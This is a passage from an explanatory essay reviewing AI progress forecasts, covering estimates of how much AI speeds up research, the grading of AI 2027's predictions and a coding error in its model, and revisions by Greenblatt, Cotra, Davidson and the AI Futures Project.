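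In an essay written soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared in 2026, Todd gave more weight to the need for computing power. He put the gain in researchers' productivity at about 1.6 times, well below the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported, and calculated that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He also noted that METR's tasks are cleaner than much of what researchers do, and guessed that AI could automate less than half of their work. He still thought that, even without acceleration, existing trends would probably lead to something like human-level general AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years.

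Todd's 1.2 and the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated in November could both be right. If they are, AI's boost to the rate of progress grew from 20% to 70% in about half a year, despite the bottlenecks Todd described.

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* initially predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. A programming error had also made the original model overstate the help from partly automated research. In one example, AI that was halfway to a superhuman coder should have multiplied the rate of progress by 1.87, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. The error made the median forecast date about nine months earlier.

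Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the best models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run rate of every 210 days, but there was no large jump of the kind he had considered possible.

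Older forecasts often erred the other way, by expecting slower progress. In 2020 Cotra compared the computing power needed to train an AI with that of the human brain, and got a median of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. A later model by Davidson gave 2040 for human-level general AI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than either forecaster expected, and with newer data Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

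The AI Futures Project has also moved its own dates back and forth. In December 2025 it pushed its forecasts later and decided that it had been overestimating how much partly automated research speeds up progress. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 in August 2026. In November 2026, METR's figures suggested that the group had been underestimating the speedup from partly automated research.
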